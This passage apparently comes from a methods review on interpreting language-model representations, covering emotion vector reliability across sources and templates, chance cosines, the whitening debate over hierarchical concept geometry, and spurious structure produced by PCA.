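The arousal correlation, averaged over the two models, is 0.19 with Apertus's stories and 0.43 with Gemma's. Averaged over the two sets of stories, it is 0.31 for both models. The difference in arousal therefore comes almost entirely from the stories. Apertus shows a much clearer arousal axis on Gemma's stories than on its own, so a model does not necessarily do best on its own writing. Valence barely depends on which model wrote the stories.

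Van der Ben and colleagues suspect that Gemma's stories vary more in intensity and physical signs of arousal, but they did not analyze the texts. Each writer produced only one set, with nine stories per emotion, so the difference could also come from the particular stories in each set. A second set from each writer would show whether it does.

Xing, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared seven sources in *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* They extracted vectors for anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise from three models that accept both text and images. Three of the sources were sets of stories, each written by a different language model. The other four were two collections of photographed faces (AffectNet and RAF-DB), a set of computer-generated portraits and a set of computer-generated scenes.

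Two of the story sets came from the same procedure but different writers, Qwen3-Max and the smaller Qwen3-VL. In all three models, the second component's correlation with human arousal ratings was between 0.25 and 0.30 for the Qwen3-Max stories and between 0.78 and 0.81 for the Qwen3-VL stories. Both sets had about 1,200 stories per emotion, so a small sample cannot explain this difference.

Filtering the stories reversed which set had the higher correlations. When Xing and colleagues kept only stories whose emotion Qwen3-VL identified correctly, the correlations for Qwen3-Max's stories rose to between 0.77 and 0.83, and those for Qwen3-VL's fell to between 0.59 and 0.66. This seemingly harmless removal of unclear examples changed which set appeared to contain an arousal axis.

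Each of these correlations uses only six emotions, and six random points give a correlation of 0.6 or stronger, in either direction, about one time in five. The components can also rotate, as they did with short word lists. The study also compared distances, which rotation does not affect. For each set of vectors, Xing and colleagues listed the 15 distances between pairs of emotions, then computed the rank correlation between lists. Changing the source texts or images altered the geometry more than changing the model did. The median correlation was 0.66 across sources with the same model and 0.95 across models with the same source.

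Much of the disagreement came from RAF-DB. The distances between its emotion vectors had a median correlation of 0.04 with those from other sources, compared with 0.75 among the rest. In all three models, the RAF-DB vectors put disgust close to happiness and fear close to anger, while the other sources more often put disgust near anger and fear near surprise. Of the 50 RAF-DB images that best matched Qwen3-VL's disgust vector, 8% showed disgust, 46% happiness and 44% a neutral face. With AffectNet, 80% showed disgust. The RAF-DB vectors still contained information about disgust, because classifying the images with all six vectors identified 60% of the disgusted faces.

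RAF-DB, the source whose geometry differed most from the others, also had the highest average arousal correlation, 0.89. A researcher who chose the source that best matched human ratings would have picked RAF-DB.

### The crossed design

To measure how much a result depends on wording, a researcher can put every concept in every template, with several texts for each combination. This is called a crossed design. Each activation then divides into five parts:

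activation = mean + concept + template + interaction + noise

The mean is the average over all the texts. The concept term is the difference between a concept's average and that mean, and the template term is the same difference for a template's average. The interaction is the effect of combining a specific concept with a specific template, beyond those two terms. For example, "I was trembling because I felt ..." fits "terrified" better than "serene", so it may affect the two words differently. Noise is the remaining variation between texts with the same concept and template.

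Suppose that two emotions have the following average positions along one direction. The numbers are invented.

| | Template A | Template B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| joyful | 6 | 8 | 7 |
| gloomy | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Average | 4 | 8 | 6 |

The concept terms are +1 for joyful and −1 for gloomy, and the template terms are −2 for A and +2 for B. These predict 5 for joyful in template A. The actual value is 6, so the interaction term for that pair is +1.

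If the researcher had tested joyful only in template B and gloomy only in template A, the difference would have been 6. The concepts would have contributed 2 and the templates 4, but the researcher could not have separated the two from the data. In the crossed design, each concept gets the same template shifts, so these cancel when the researcher compares concepts, but the interaction between concept and template does not.

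If the templates are a random sample from those the researcher could have used, and there are enough texts to make the noise negligible, the reliability with T templates is

reliability = concept variance / (concept variance + interaction variance / T)

Reliability is the correlation to expect between the concepts' positions in two studies that each draw their own T templates. If the concept variance is 1 and the interaction variance is 2, the reliability with one template is 1/(1 + 2) = 0.33, however many texts use that template. With ten templates it is 1/(1 + 2/10) = 0.83, and reaching 0.9 takes 18.

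For whole vectors, one can sum the variances over all dimensions, and the cosine between vectors for the same concept under two templates then estimates the reliability of a single template. The same applies to sources. In the study by Xing and colleagues, vectors for the same emotion from two story sets had an average cosine between 0.60 and 0.71. If the reliability of one story set is 0.65, the reliability of an average over three would be about 0.85. The cosine between story and image vectors was only 0.15 to 0.31. A value of 0.25 means that the interaction variance is three times the concept variance, so most of a "fear" vector from a single source is specific to that source.

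The cosine is not enough to identify the kind of interaction this is. Cheng and Kriegeskorte tried to predict the activations under one prompt from those under another, using increasingly flexible transformations and testing them on new items. A shift (the template term), rotation and uniform scaling together explained much of the change, but did not recover the geometry under the second prompt. They came close only with transformations that stretch and mix directions, which change the relative distances between concepts. Rotation can make the cosine between two versions of a concept vector very low without changing those distances, so a study of templates should report both cosines and a comparison of distances.

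### Averages, held-out templates and families

Averaging over templates makes the concept vectors more reliable, but it can hide differences between templates. In the table above, joyful and gloomy are 2 apart on average, although they are 4 apart in template A and identical in template B. Likewise, an average valence correlation of 0.6 over ten templates could mean that all ten gave about 0.6, or that five gave 0.9 and five gave 0.3. These two cases support different claims, so the researcher should report the result for each template, or at least the range, alongside the average.

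Testing on held-out templates is stricter. The researcher finds the direction with some templates and measures its performance on others that were not used to choose the direction, the layer or the cutoff. A probe trained on a mix of ten templates can do well on new statements in those ten by learning a different cue for each, but it will fail on an eleventh if the cues have nothing in common. The truth study's transfer test, from bare statements to instructed ones, is a small version of this.

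Both checks rely on the templates being substantially different. "Is this statement correct?" and "Is the following statement correct?" are almost the same template and will probably produce almost the same interactions. If the interactions of T templates have an average correlation of r with one another, they reduce the error only as much as T/(1 + (T − 1)r) independent ones would. Ten templates with r = 0.8 are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones, so the reliability in the worked example would be 0.38 rather than 0.83.

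The remedy is to resample families of templates. The researcher groups near-duplicates before seeing the results, draws whole families at random with replacement, and recomputes the analysis with all the templates in each family drawn. Drawing single templates would make the interval too narrow, because a near-duplicate of an omitted template usually remains in the sample. The held-out test should leave out whole families for the same reason. The five truth templates behave more like two families, the bare statement and the instructed group. That is too few for a useful bootstrap, so it is better to show the result for each. The stories in the Claude study likewise come from one writer and one story prompt, so resampling them cannot show what another writer would have produced.

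### When context is part of the meaning

One could object that context shouldn't be treated as contamination, because a word's meaning depends on it. "Bank" should have different representations next to "river" and "loan". A model may also need to represent a statement's truth differently when judging the statement than when only reading it. Cheng and Kriegeskorte's results support this view, since prompts moved the geometry toward the structure of the task. If the objection is right, averaging over prompts would remove the effects that researchers should study.

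The objection is valid because whether an interaction is an error depends on the claim being tested. It is an error if the claim is that a model has one truth direction, but evidence if the claim is that the direction changes when the model has to answer. But the second claim needs its own test, because irrelevant wording also changes activations, as the random prompts on BERT and GPT-2 showed. The researcher can write several templates with different wording for each kind of context, such as five that ask about emotion and five that ask about topic. Differences between the groups that persist across wordings are a finding about context, while differences within a group count as error. A few nonsense templates of the same length show how much any extra text would change the result.

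Vectors extracted from different contexts can differ a lot and still share a small component that is enough to change a model's output. Xing and colleagues added emotion vectors to models' activations while the models processed photographs of faces. Vectors extracted from stories changed the reported emotion about as effectively as vectors extracted from images, although the cosine between the two kinds was only about 0.2 to 0.3.

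## Why unrelated concepts look orthogonal in high dimensions

In a space with thousands of dimensions, two random directions almost never have a cosine as high as 0.2 to 0.3. Story and image vectors for the same emotion have a cosine in that range, so they are more similar than the low number suggests. Researchers need to know what cosines chance produces before they claim that two concepts are related or that they are orthogonal (at right angles).

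### The cosine that chance produces

Take two random vectors u and v of length 1 in d dimensions, each equally likely to point in any direction. Rotating both together doesn't change the cosine between them, so one can turn the space until v lies along the first axis. The cosine is then simply the first coordinate of u. Positive and negative values are equally likely, so its mean is 0. The d squared coordinates of u add up to 1 and no axis is special, so each squared coordinate averages 1/d. The standard deviation of the cosine is therefore

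1/√d

The cosine between two random vectors has a standard deviation of 0.71 in two dimensions and 0.022 in 2,048 dimensions, the width of the small open model Gemma-2B. At that width, 95% of random pairs have a cosine between −0.043 and 0.043, and a cosine of 0.2 would be nine standard deviations from zero. Even among 171 random vectors, which form 14,535 pairs, the largest cosine would typically be about 0.09.

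The formula assumes that the vectors spread equally in all directions, which real concept vectors do not. If a share p₁ of their variance lies along the first principal component, p₂ along the second and so on, the standard deviation is roughly

√(p₁² + p₂² + p₃² + ...)

With d equal shares, the standard deviation is again 1/√d. But the first three components of Hollowell's emotion vectors account for 26.7%, 13.4% and 11.6% of the variance, and those three alone give a standard deviation of about 0.32, as if the space had only ten dimensions. A cosine of 0.3 between two of these emotion vectors is therefore unremarkable, though it would be extremely unlikely between two random directions in the model's full space.

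### Why a few points always form a polytope

The convex hull of a set of points is the smallest shape without dents that contains them all, such as a triangle for three points. In any number of dimensions, such a shape is called a polytope. Five points span at most four dimensions, so their hull has no volume in a 2,048-dimensional space, just as a triangle has no volume in three dimensions. A sixth random point therefore has zero probability of landing inside it.

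Any small set of concept vectors with some random variation will form a simplex, the general version of a triangle or tetrahedron, in which every point is a corner. In 2,048 dimensions, this holds for up to 2,049 points. For larger sets, a theorem by Imre Bárány and Zoltán Füredi implies that a new random point is likely to fall inside the convex hull of the existing points only if their number is exponentially large in the dimension.

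### Concept hierarchies in Gemma-2B

Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, reported right angles and polytopes as findings about how language models represent meaning. They studied unembeddings, which are fixed vectors, one for each token. To predict the next token, a model takes the dot product of its final activation with each unembedding. A larger dot product makes that token more probable.

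Their theory starts from what a concept vector should do. Adding the "animal" vector to the final activation should make animal words more probable without favoring mammals over birds. They prove that the "animal" vector must then be orthogonal to whatever "mammal" adds to it:

animal · (mammal − animal) = 0

They represent a category such as {mammal, bird, fish} as a polytope with the concept vectors at its corners.

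Whether two vectors are at right angles depends on the coordinates, and the model's behavior doesn't determine those. If one stretches all the unembeddings along some direction and shrinks the activations to match, every prediction stays the same, but the angles between unembeddings change. Park and colleagues argue for coordinates in which concepts that can vary independently, such as the language of a word and its gender, are orthogonal. They call the resulting way of measuring angles the causal inner product, and estimate it by whitening:

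g(y) = Σ^(−1/2) (γ(y) − μ)

Here γ(y) is the raw unembedding of token y, and μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the unembeddings of the whole vocabulary.

They tested this on 593 noun and 364 verb categories from WordNet, a database that arranges English words by meaning. Each category had at least 50 words in Gemma's vocabulary. They estimated each category's vector with a variant of linear discriminant analysis, which looks for a direction along which the category's words have large and similar positions. The cosine between a parent vector and the difference between the child and parent vectors was close to 0, as predicted. When they estimated the vectors from 70% of each category's words, the remaining 30% were also close to the predicted position, while random words were near zero.

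They also report an intervention in which adding a vector that points from "plant" to "animal" raised the log-odds of animal words over plant words by 5.1 on average, but changed the log-odds of reptile words over mammal words by only −0.06. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because each figure is a dot product between a concept vector and the unembeddings. It therefore measures the same geometry again, using words that helped define the vector.

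### Opposite emotions and nonsense categories

In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* (2025), Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues ran the same code on categories that should not fit the theory. They first tested emotions, expecting joy words to have negative positions along the sadness direction because joy and sadness are opposites, but the words were spread around zero. They then made five nonsense categories of about 100 unrelated words each, such as "toaster", "penguin" and "submarine". The plots, including the simplices, looked much like those for animals. Animal categories gave similar plots even with random, untrained unembeddings. In the conference abstract, Golechha and colleagues call the original results "trivially true" in high-dimensional spaces.

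They are right about the simplices. But a reader of their earlier post, *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*, noticed a difference after drawing tokens at random from Gemma's vocabulary. The random categories also formed simplices, but their points lay closer to the center than those of the animals. One would expect this if animal words have something in common. If n whitened words of equal length have an average cosine of r with one another, the squared length of their mean, relative to that of a single word, is

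1/n + r(1 − 1/n)

If a category contains 100 unrelated words, each represented by a unit-length vector, the squared length of their average is 0.01. An average cosine of 0.05 between the words raises this to about 0.06, which puts the category's corner of the simplex 2.4 times as far from the center. The size of the simplex therefore contains information about the categories, although its shape does not.

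The emotion test is less convincing. In a reply to the earlier post, Park estimated both vectors from the critics' own word lists and found a cosine of 0.22 between sadness and joy, which is ten times the chance standard deviation. A positive cosine makes sense because the whitening step subtracts the mean of the whole vocabulary, and joy and sadness words both differ from the average token in being about emotion. Subtracting the mean of the emotion words instead would probably make the cosine negative. Park also found a cosine of 0.68 between sadness and sadness − joy. Two unrelated vectors of equal length would give 0.71, while the theory predicts 0 for a parent and child, so this pair does not look hierarchical.

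A commenter on the longer critique pointed out that the mammals are bound to score high on both the "animal" and "mammal" axes, because the first is computed from a list that includes the mammals and the second from the mammals alone. The same is true of "random 1" and the combined list of nonsense words. The original plot is therefore not evidence of a hierarchy, and the nonsense plot doesn't show that nonsense categories would pass a test on held-out words.

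### An invented hierarchy of six tokens

To explain why orthogonality is so easy to get, Golechha and colleagues imagine a vocabulary of six tokens, a to f, in a model with at least as many dimensions as tokens. They call a, b and c "bleggs" and the rest "rubes". They then divide the bleggs into a "lant" (a), a "nant" (b) and a "blip" (c). Whitening makes the six vectors orthogonal whatever they were before, so one can write a as (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0), b as (0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0) and so on. The vector for a category is the average of its tokens:

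blegg = (1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 0, 0, 0)

lant − blegg = (2/3, −1/3, −1/3, 0, 0, 0)

Their dot product is 2/9 − 1/9 − 1/9 = 0, exactly as the theory requires of a real hierarchy. Any other way of sorting the six letters would work equally well. (Subtracting the mean before whitening gives the tokens cosines of −1/5 instead of 0, but the dot product between parent and difference is still zero.)

Gemma has about 256,000 tokens and only 2,048 dimensions, so whitening cannot make them all orthogonal. It does still fix the average. *Whitening Inverts the Hierarchy* (2026) lists what must be true of any N points after whitening with their own mean and covariance, including that their new covariance is exactly the identity matrix. It follows that if the whitened vectors have similar lengths, the average squared cosine between different tokens is about

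1/d − 1/N

This is zero when there are as many dimensions as tokens, as in the six-token case. For Gemma, its square root is 0.022, the same as for random directions. Any unembedding matrix of that size, trained or not, would give roughly this value, so finding that most tokens are nearly orthogonal after whitening is not evidence of what the model learned.

However, whitening doesn't determine the cosine between any specific pair of vectors. Synonyms can stay close together as long as enough other pairs are closer to orthogonal. When there are more tokens than dimensions, an invented hierarchy fits only approximately, and a real one can fit better or worse.

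### The baselines in the final version

Park agreed that the first version of the study had too few baselines, and the final version has several. The table compares the real categories with two of these baselines, using the cosine between the parent vector and the child-minus-parent difference.

| Vectors | Estimated from all words | Estimated from separate 70% samples |
|---|---|---|
| Real categories | near 0 | near 0 |
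| Real categories, random parent | far from 0 | far from 0 |
| Shuffled unembeddings | near 0 | around −0.2 |

The random-parent baseline rules out the simplest form of the objection, that any two vectors in 2,048 dimensions are nearly orthogonal. The difference vector is the child minus the parent, so if the child and parent are unrelated and equally long, the cosine between the difference and the parent is −0.71, not the 0 expected of two independent vectors.

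Shuffling the unembeddings gives each word another word's vector. This destroys the meaning of the categories, but each child category's words still belong to its parent category. With all words included, the shuffled vectors gave cosines near 0, just like the real ones. This happens because, as in the six-token example, when token vectors are nearly orthogonal, the average of a parent's words and the average of any subset of them automatically satisfy the theorem. The original test therefore could not distinguish animals and mammals from an arbitrary list of words and a subset of it.

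Park and colleagues then drew a separate 70% sample of words for each category, so a child's sample was no longer contained in its parent's. The cosines for real categories stayed near 0, while the shuffled ones fell to around −0.2. A calculation with plain averages shows that sampling noise explains this drop. Subtracting the parent's average from the child's puts the parent's noise into the difference with a minus sign. For random vectors and a parent with twice as many words as the child, the expected cosine is −0.24.

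The real categories don't show this effect, which suggests that their words share a component large enough to outweigh the noise, and that mammals have about as much of the "animal" component as other animals do. Arbitrary lists don't have this property, so the result isn't trivial. The difference between the real and shuffled vectors in the split test and the positions of held-out words are the evidence for it, since a cosine near 0 would not have been enough.

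The right angles need not come from anything specific to language models. In *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, Nava and Wyart (2026) built artificial embeddings from the single rule that words appear together less often the farther apart they are in WordNet. These embeddings gave nearly the same right angles under the 70% test, but shuffled parents did not give them.

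### Is whitening the right choice?

When Park and colleagues subtracted the mean without whitening, the cosines for real categories were no longer close to 0. This is consistent with their theory, which predicts right angles only under the causal inner product, but it means that the claim "hierarchies are orthogonal" depends on both the model and the choice of coordinates.

Whitening has some practical support. In *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025), a network learned to break each unembedding into a few interpretable features, and without whitening the features had no coherent meaning. But whitening can be useful even if independent concepts aren't orthogonal in the whitened coordinates. In *Concepts Whisper While Syntax Shouts*, Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal (2026) tested whether whitening helps to carry concept vectors from one language to another.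 Across 17 models and four language pairs, whitening beat a standard alignment method 50.3% of the time. A control that stretched the space by the same amounts in random directions beat the standard method 51.0% of the time. Neither did better than chance, so the test doesn't support the causal inner product, but it also provides little evidence about whether hierarchies are orthogonal under it.

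Park and colleagues note that their whitening method works only for the final layer. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) points out that the method also handles only concepts that correspond to single tokens, so it cannot place "Babe Ruth" among baseball players. Studies of activations from the middle of a model, such as the emotion studies, have no equivalent argument for whitening with the unembeddings.

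### When everything looks similar

Raw activations have the opposite problem. They tend to lie in a narrow cone, a property called anisotropy, so even unrelated texts have high cosines. Suppose every activation is the sum of a common part of length m and an individual part of length s, and that the individual parts are orthogonal to the common part and to one another. The cosine between any two activations is then

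m² / (m² + s²)

Unrelated texts have a cosine of 0.8 if the common part is twice as long as the individual part, and 0.9 if it is three times as long.

A few coordinates often account for much of the common part. Rogue dimensions are coordinates that are far larger or more variable than the rest. Massive activations are extreme values at a few specific tokens, often the first in a text. A single massive activation can dominate an average. If a coordinate is 10,000 at the first token of a 200-token text and close to zero elsewhere, its mean over the text is about 50.

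An invented example shows how the usual corrections affect cosine similarity. Suppose an activation has 2,048 coordinates. All but one have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and their values are unrelated between texts. The remaining coordinate has mean 100 and standard deviation 30. The table gives the expected cosine for two pairs of unrelated texts.

| Treatment | Large coordinate is 130 in both texts | 130 in one text, 70 in the other |
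|---|---|---|
| None | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| Subtract each coordinate's mean (centering) | 0.31 | −0.31 |
| Also divide by its standard deviation (standardizing) | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Before centering or standardizing, both pairs look like near-synonyms. Centering removes the constant part, but the large coordinate still varies so much that it alone makes one pair look related and the other opposed. Standardizing gives that coordinate the same weight as the others.

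Centering also affects baselines. Nava and Wyart subtracted the global mean when they repeated their analysis on unwhitened vectors, because a component common to all words can make even shuffled words appear to fit the predicted tree.

Each of these corrections can affect the result. Dividing by the standard deviation enlarges coordinates that hardly vary and may contain mostly noise, and it shrinks large coordinates that the model may use. In six of the eight models that Acharya and colleagues tested, parts of speech were easier to read from the directions in which the unembeddings vary most than from those in which they vary least. Standardizing or whitening the data in a study of grammar could therefore weaken the relevant signal. If a finding appears under only one treatment, the researcher should say which one and why it suits the claim.

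### What to compare a cosine with

A claim that two concepts are related needs a comparison with pairs that are not, taken from the same layer and treated in the same way. If unrelated texts have an average raw cosine of b, then in the simple model above a raw cosine of c corresponds to

(c − b) / (1 − b)

after centering. With b = 0.9, a raw cosine of 0.95 becomes 0.5, and a raw cosine of 0.9 becomes 0.

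The value 1/√d is a suitable baseline only when the vectors spread evenly in all directions and the analysis has not changed their distribution. *Whitening Inverts the Hierarchy* uses a safer null model, which generates random points with the same covariance as the real ones and puts them through the same steps. This also accounts for easily overlooked side effects of those steps. For 5,000 random points in 768 dimensions, whitening reduces the standard deviation of the vectors' lengths from 0.707 to 0.649, so comparing whitened data with the textbook value of 0.707 would show a difference even if the data were random.

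A claim of orthogonality is harder to support because chance and noise both produce cosines near zero. It needs a baseline that gives some other value, like the shuffled categories in the split test. It also needs evidence that the vectors are precise enough for a relation to show up at all. The researcher can estimate each concept vector twice, from separate halves of the texts, and compute the cosine between the two estimates. If these are r₁ for one concept and r₂ for another, noise shrinks the cosine between the half-sample vectors of the two concepts to about

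true cosine × √(r₁r₂)

If two estimates of "joy" have a cosine of only 0.4 with each other, and the same is true of "fear", a true cosine of −0.5 between "joy" and "fear" would appear as −0.2. The two opposed emotions could then look nearly unrelated.

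## Curves and dominant axes that principal component analysis produces by itself

The plots that PCA produces depend only on the table of dot products between every pair of points. If the order or choice of the points gives this table a regular pattern, PCA turns the pattern into smooth curves and large components, even if the network learned no such structure.

The invented emotions are small enough to check by hand. After subtracting the mean, joyful was (2, 3), calm was (1, −2) and gloomy was (−3, −1). Their dot products are:

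| | joyful | calm | gloomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| joyful | 13 | −4 | −9 |
| calm | −4 | 5 | −1 |
| gloomy | −9 | −1 | 10 |

The positions of the points on each principal component form an eigenvector of this table, a list of numbers that keeps its proportions when the table multiplies it. For the list (5, −1, −4), the first row gives 13 × 5 + (−4) × (−1) + (−9) × (−4) = 105, and the other two give −21 and −84. These are 21 times the original numbers, so the eigenvalue is 21. Dividing the list by √2 gives the positions on the first component, 3.5, −0.7 and −2.8. The diagonal of the table adds up to 28, which is the total spread, so the first component explains 21/28, or 75%, of the variance.

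### Why ordered points give waves

Suppose n items form a ring, like the twelve months, and the similarity of two items depends only on how many places apart they are. Each row of the table is then the row above it shifted by one place. Mathematicians call such a table circulant, and its eigenvectors are waves. To see why, write g(m) for the dot product of two items m places apart, and multiply the table by a cosine wave that goes around the ring k times. The result for item i is the sum, over all m, of

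g(m) cos(2πk(i + m)/n) = g(m) [cos(2πki/n) cos(2πkm/n) − sin(2πki/n) sin(2πkm/n)]

Similarity is the same in both directions, so the sine terms for m and −m cancel. This leaves the original wave, cos(2πki/n), multiplied by a number that does not depend on i, so the wave is an eigenvector whatever the values of g. The matching sine wave has the same eigenvalue, and plotting one against the other gives a circle.

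A sequence with two ends, such as the years of a century, gives a table that is only nearly circulant, and the waves come in half-cycles. If similarity falls off gradually with distance, the slowest waves have the largest eigenvalues, and an item's position on component k is roughly proportional to cos(kθ), where θ runs from 0 at the first item to 180 degrees at the last. Because cos 2θ = 2cos²θ − 1, plotting the second component against the first gives a parabola, which researchers call an arch or horseshoe. Plotting the third against the first gives an S-curve, and the third against the second gives a loop that crosses itself. These are all Lissajous curves, the figures produced by plotting one wave against another of a different frequency.

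An arch is good evidence that neighboring items have similar representations. An evenly sampled sequence of this kind always turns in the middle, so the arch is not evidence that a second property rises and falls along the sequence or that something changes at the turning point.

### Random walks

The pattern appears even when every step is random. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, analyzed a path in which each position is the previous one plus a random step. In a space with many more dimensions than steps, the steps are almost perpendicular. By the Pythagorean theorem, the squared distance between two positions is proportional to the number of steps between them, so their similarity depends only on their order along the path.

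Their derivation uses a matrix that undoes the adding-up of steps. Multiplying this matrix by its own transpose gives a table with 2 along the diagonal, −1 beside it and 0 elsewhere, apart from one corner. For a long walk, this table is nearly circulant, with eigenvalues 2[1 − cos(πk/n)]. The similarity table has the same waves as eigenvectors, but its eigenvalues are the reciprocals, which for small k are close to n²/(π²k²). The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + ... is π²/6, so component k explains a share of

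6/(π²k²)

When principal component analysis is applied to a long random walk in many dimensions, the first component explains 61% of the variance and the second explains 15%, or 76% together. The first twelve components explain about 95%. The path therefore looks almost two-dimensional, even though its steps have no preferred direction.

Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein tested this on a random walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions. For the first five components, the predicted and simulated curves mostly differed by less than the width of the plotted lines. The result also held when some directions had larger steps than others, and when the walk was weakly pulled back toward its starting point. With a pull of 0.01% of the distance to the starting point at each step, the plots were almost identical to those of a walk with no pull, but with a pull of 10% they were unrecognizable.

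Principal component analysis was also applied to the parameters of ResNet-50, an image classifier with about 25 million parameters, as they changed during training. The shares of variance resembled those of a random walk, except that the first component's share was larger, especially near the end of training. Training is not random, since the classifier improves, but a random walk would have produced most of the plot's shape. The evidence that training moved in a consistent direction is the extra variance in the first component.

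Economists have the same problem with quantities that drift over time. *Spurious Factor Analysis* (Onatski and Wang, 2021) showed that a few principal components absorb nearly all the variation in a large set of such series, even when the series share no common factor. The standard criteria for choosing the number of factors also indicate a few common factors in such data, so they don't protect against this error.

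### Smoothness and shifts

*Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis* (Shinn, 2023) showed that PCA can produce wave-shaped components from data that contain no oscillation, provided the data are smooth or contain the same signal at slightly different times. A commentary, *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best* (Dyer and Kording, 2023), compares this to a filter that keeps only slow changes. Many different signals look alike after such filtering, so similar components can come from very different data.

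Smoothness works as in the derivation above. If the values at two moments are more alike the closer the moments are, the table of similarities between moments is nearly circulant. Shifts work differently. Suppose neuron i responds with the same bell-shaped signal z(t) as the others, scaled by a<sub>i</sub>, but starts early by a small time τ<sub>i</sub>. Then

a<sub>i</sub> z(t + τ<sub>i</sub>) ≈ a<sub>i</sub> z(t) + a<sub>i</sub> τ<sub>i</sub> z′(t)

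The second term has the shape of the signal's rate of change, a rise followed by a dip. PCA returns it as a separate component, although there is only one signal. *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* gives this explanation for its second and third components in a memory task, which closely resembled the first and second derivatives of the leading component. With larger shifts, the original shape disappears. In a blog demonstration, Konstantin (2012) made 1,000 randomly shifted copies of one list of numbers, and the main components were sine and cosine waves.

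The same could happen with stories that reach their emotional peak at different points. If a researcher lines up the activations by token number, some components may reflect only these differences in timing.

Shinn warns that ordinary cross-validation does not detect phantom oscillations, because the held-out half of the data is just as smooth as the first half and gives the same waves. A better control is artificial data that are equally smooth, or shifted by similar amounts, but lack the claimed pattern. The order of the components can also help identify phantom oscillations, which usually have one frequency per component, with slower ones explaining more variance. *From Neurons to Neutrons* (2024) used this signature to check a network trained on nuclear physics. The first two components of its embeddings for proton numbers separated even numbers from odd ones. Smoothness would have put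 this pattern last, because no pattern over a sequence of whole numbers can alternate faster.

### Which analyses of language models are exposed

Representations of numbers, dates and sizes are prone to this artifact because these concepts have a natural order. Some of the circles and timelines found in them are real and come from how words occur together in text, but an arch shows only that neighbors are similar. Checking whether the two ends meet is more informative. December and January are neighbors, so a closed circle of months, unlike an open arch, is evidence that the months are represented as a cycle.

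Token positions have an order too. *Trajectory Dynamics in Language Model Hidden States Predict Human Processing Costs* (2026) describes how hidden states tend to continue in the same direction for a few tokens, and attributes this to people planning what they say a few words at a time. This makes curved plots likely for almost any text. The study's measure is better than such a plot because it compares each state with a continuation of the recent path. Words such as "and" and "that" stand out because they are easy to predict but begin a new clause, where the states change direction.

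PCA is even more likely to produce spurious curves when the points are layers, because each layer only adds to the residual stream and adjacent layers therefore share most of their content. *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions* (2026) applied PCA to the final tokens of prompts in three models and found smooth curves with the points in order of depth. The paper presents this as a newly revealed geometric trajectory, but a running sum of random updates would also give smooth curves in the right order. The curves need to be compared with those from such sums before they can support a claim about what the models learned.

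Activation vectors also get longer with depth. In Gemma, Hollowell measured a mean length of about 940 at the first layer and 42,900 at the last. Variance depends on squared length, which grows about 2,000-fold, so a PCA that pools all the layers mostly describes the last few. Even within one layer, a dominant component may reflect length rather than content. *Falsehood and Impossibility Are Different Directions in an AI's Representation of Language* (2026) checks for this by correlating the first component with activation length and repeating the PCA after scaling every vector to length 1.

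Other studies don't rely on the shape of the plot. *Representations in Motion* (2026) uses PCA across layers only for display and computes its measures of rotation in the full space. *The Depth Flow of Token Representations Is Nonlinear* (2026) follows 25,268 tokens through the 13 hidden states of a small model, Pythia-160M, and tries to predict each token's next step from its current state. It compares these predictions with null models that don't use the current state, one of which uses the average step between the same two layers. This comparison separates movement that depends on a token's current state from movement that all tokens share.

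*A Statistical Physics of Language Model Reasoning* (2025) collected about 9,800 reasoning traces, which are also sequences of states, from eight models and found that 40 components captured roughly half the variance. These traces have only about four steps each, so they should not be compared with the random-walk figure of 61% for one component, which applies to a single long path. For thousands of short random walks in unrelated directions, 40 components would capture far less than half the variance. The concentration is therefore real, but it may come from the uneven spread of activations on any text rather than from reasoning. Applying the same analysis to ordinary paragraphs would test that.

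*Progressive Cramming* (2026) shows how much a suitable null model can change the interpretation of a PCA result. It counted the principal components needed to explain 99% of the variance in the path an embedding takes while being optimized to store a text. As a null model, it built random walks for each path with the same step sizes in shuffled order and random directions.

| Size of model | Components for the real path | Components for the random walk |
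|---|---|---|
| 135 million parameters | 13.1 | 14.7 |
| 360 million parameters | 15.3 | 18.3 |
| 8 billion parameters | 82.8 | 51.3 |

Thirteen components is few for a path through hundreds of dimensions, but it is only slightly fewer than a random walk needs. The largest model's path is more complex than a random walk, even though its 83 components are few compared with the model's thousands of dimensions.

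### Turning points in training

When training checkpoints are plotted on their principal components, a turn in their path may reflect a real change in what the network is learning, but the plot alone can't establish this. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) trained small transformers to solve regression problems from examples. Some of the networks first approached a general method, ridge regression, and then moved toward a method tailored to the tasks they had seen. This appeared as a turn on a plot of the first two components. The paper notes that a random walk would also turn, and it interprets the turn as meaningful only because separate evidence agrees.

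That evidence is the networks' error on unfamiliar tasks, which was lowest at about the time the second component turned. The turn came after 14,700 training steps with 128 training tasks and after 34,400 with 512. The researchers saved the same checkpoints in both cases, so the checkpoint schedule cannot account for the difference.

The checkpoint schedule does affect the plot, however. PCA gives every point the same weight, so a densely sampled stretch of a sequence has more influence, and an arch's turning point moves toward it. Saving checkpoints at equal intervals puts 1% of them in the first 1% of training, whereas logarithmic spacing puts roughly half of them there. These two schedules gave fairly different curves in the study, and the combined schedule used for its main results gave curves close to the logarithmic ones. Sampling every year since 1950 but only every tenth year before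 then would distort a timeline in the same way.

### How much variance a component explains by chance

For points without an order, the usual null model is a set of independent random vectors. The emotion analysis of Gemma has 171 vectors in 4,608 dimensions. Subtracting the mean leaves 170 components, so an even division would give each of them 1/170 of the variance, or 0.59%. Some random directions always have a little more than their share, and PCA puts them first. The largest component should explain about

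(1/170) × (1 + √(171/4608))² = 0.84%

Gemma's first component explains 26.7% of the variance, about 32 times the share expected under one null model. Under another, in which the 171 points come from a random walk, the expected share is 61%. The 26.7% therefore means little until the researcher says which null model applies.

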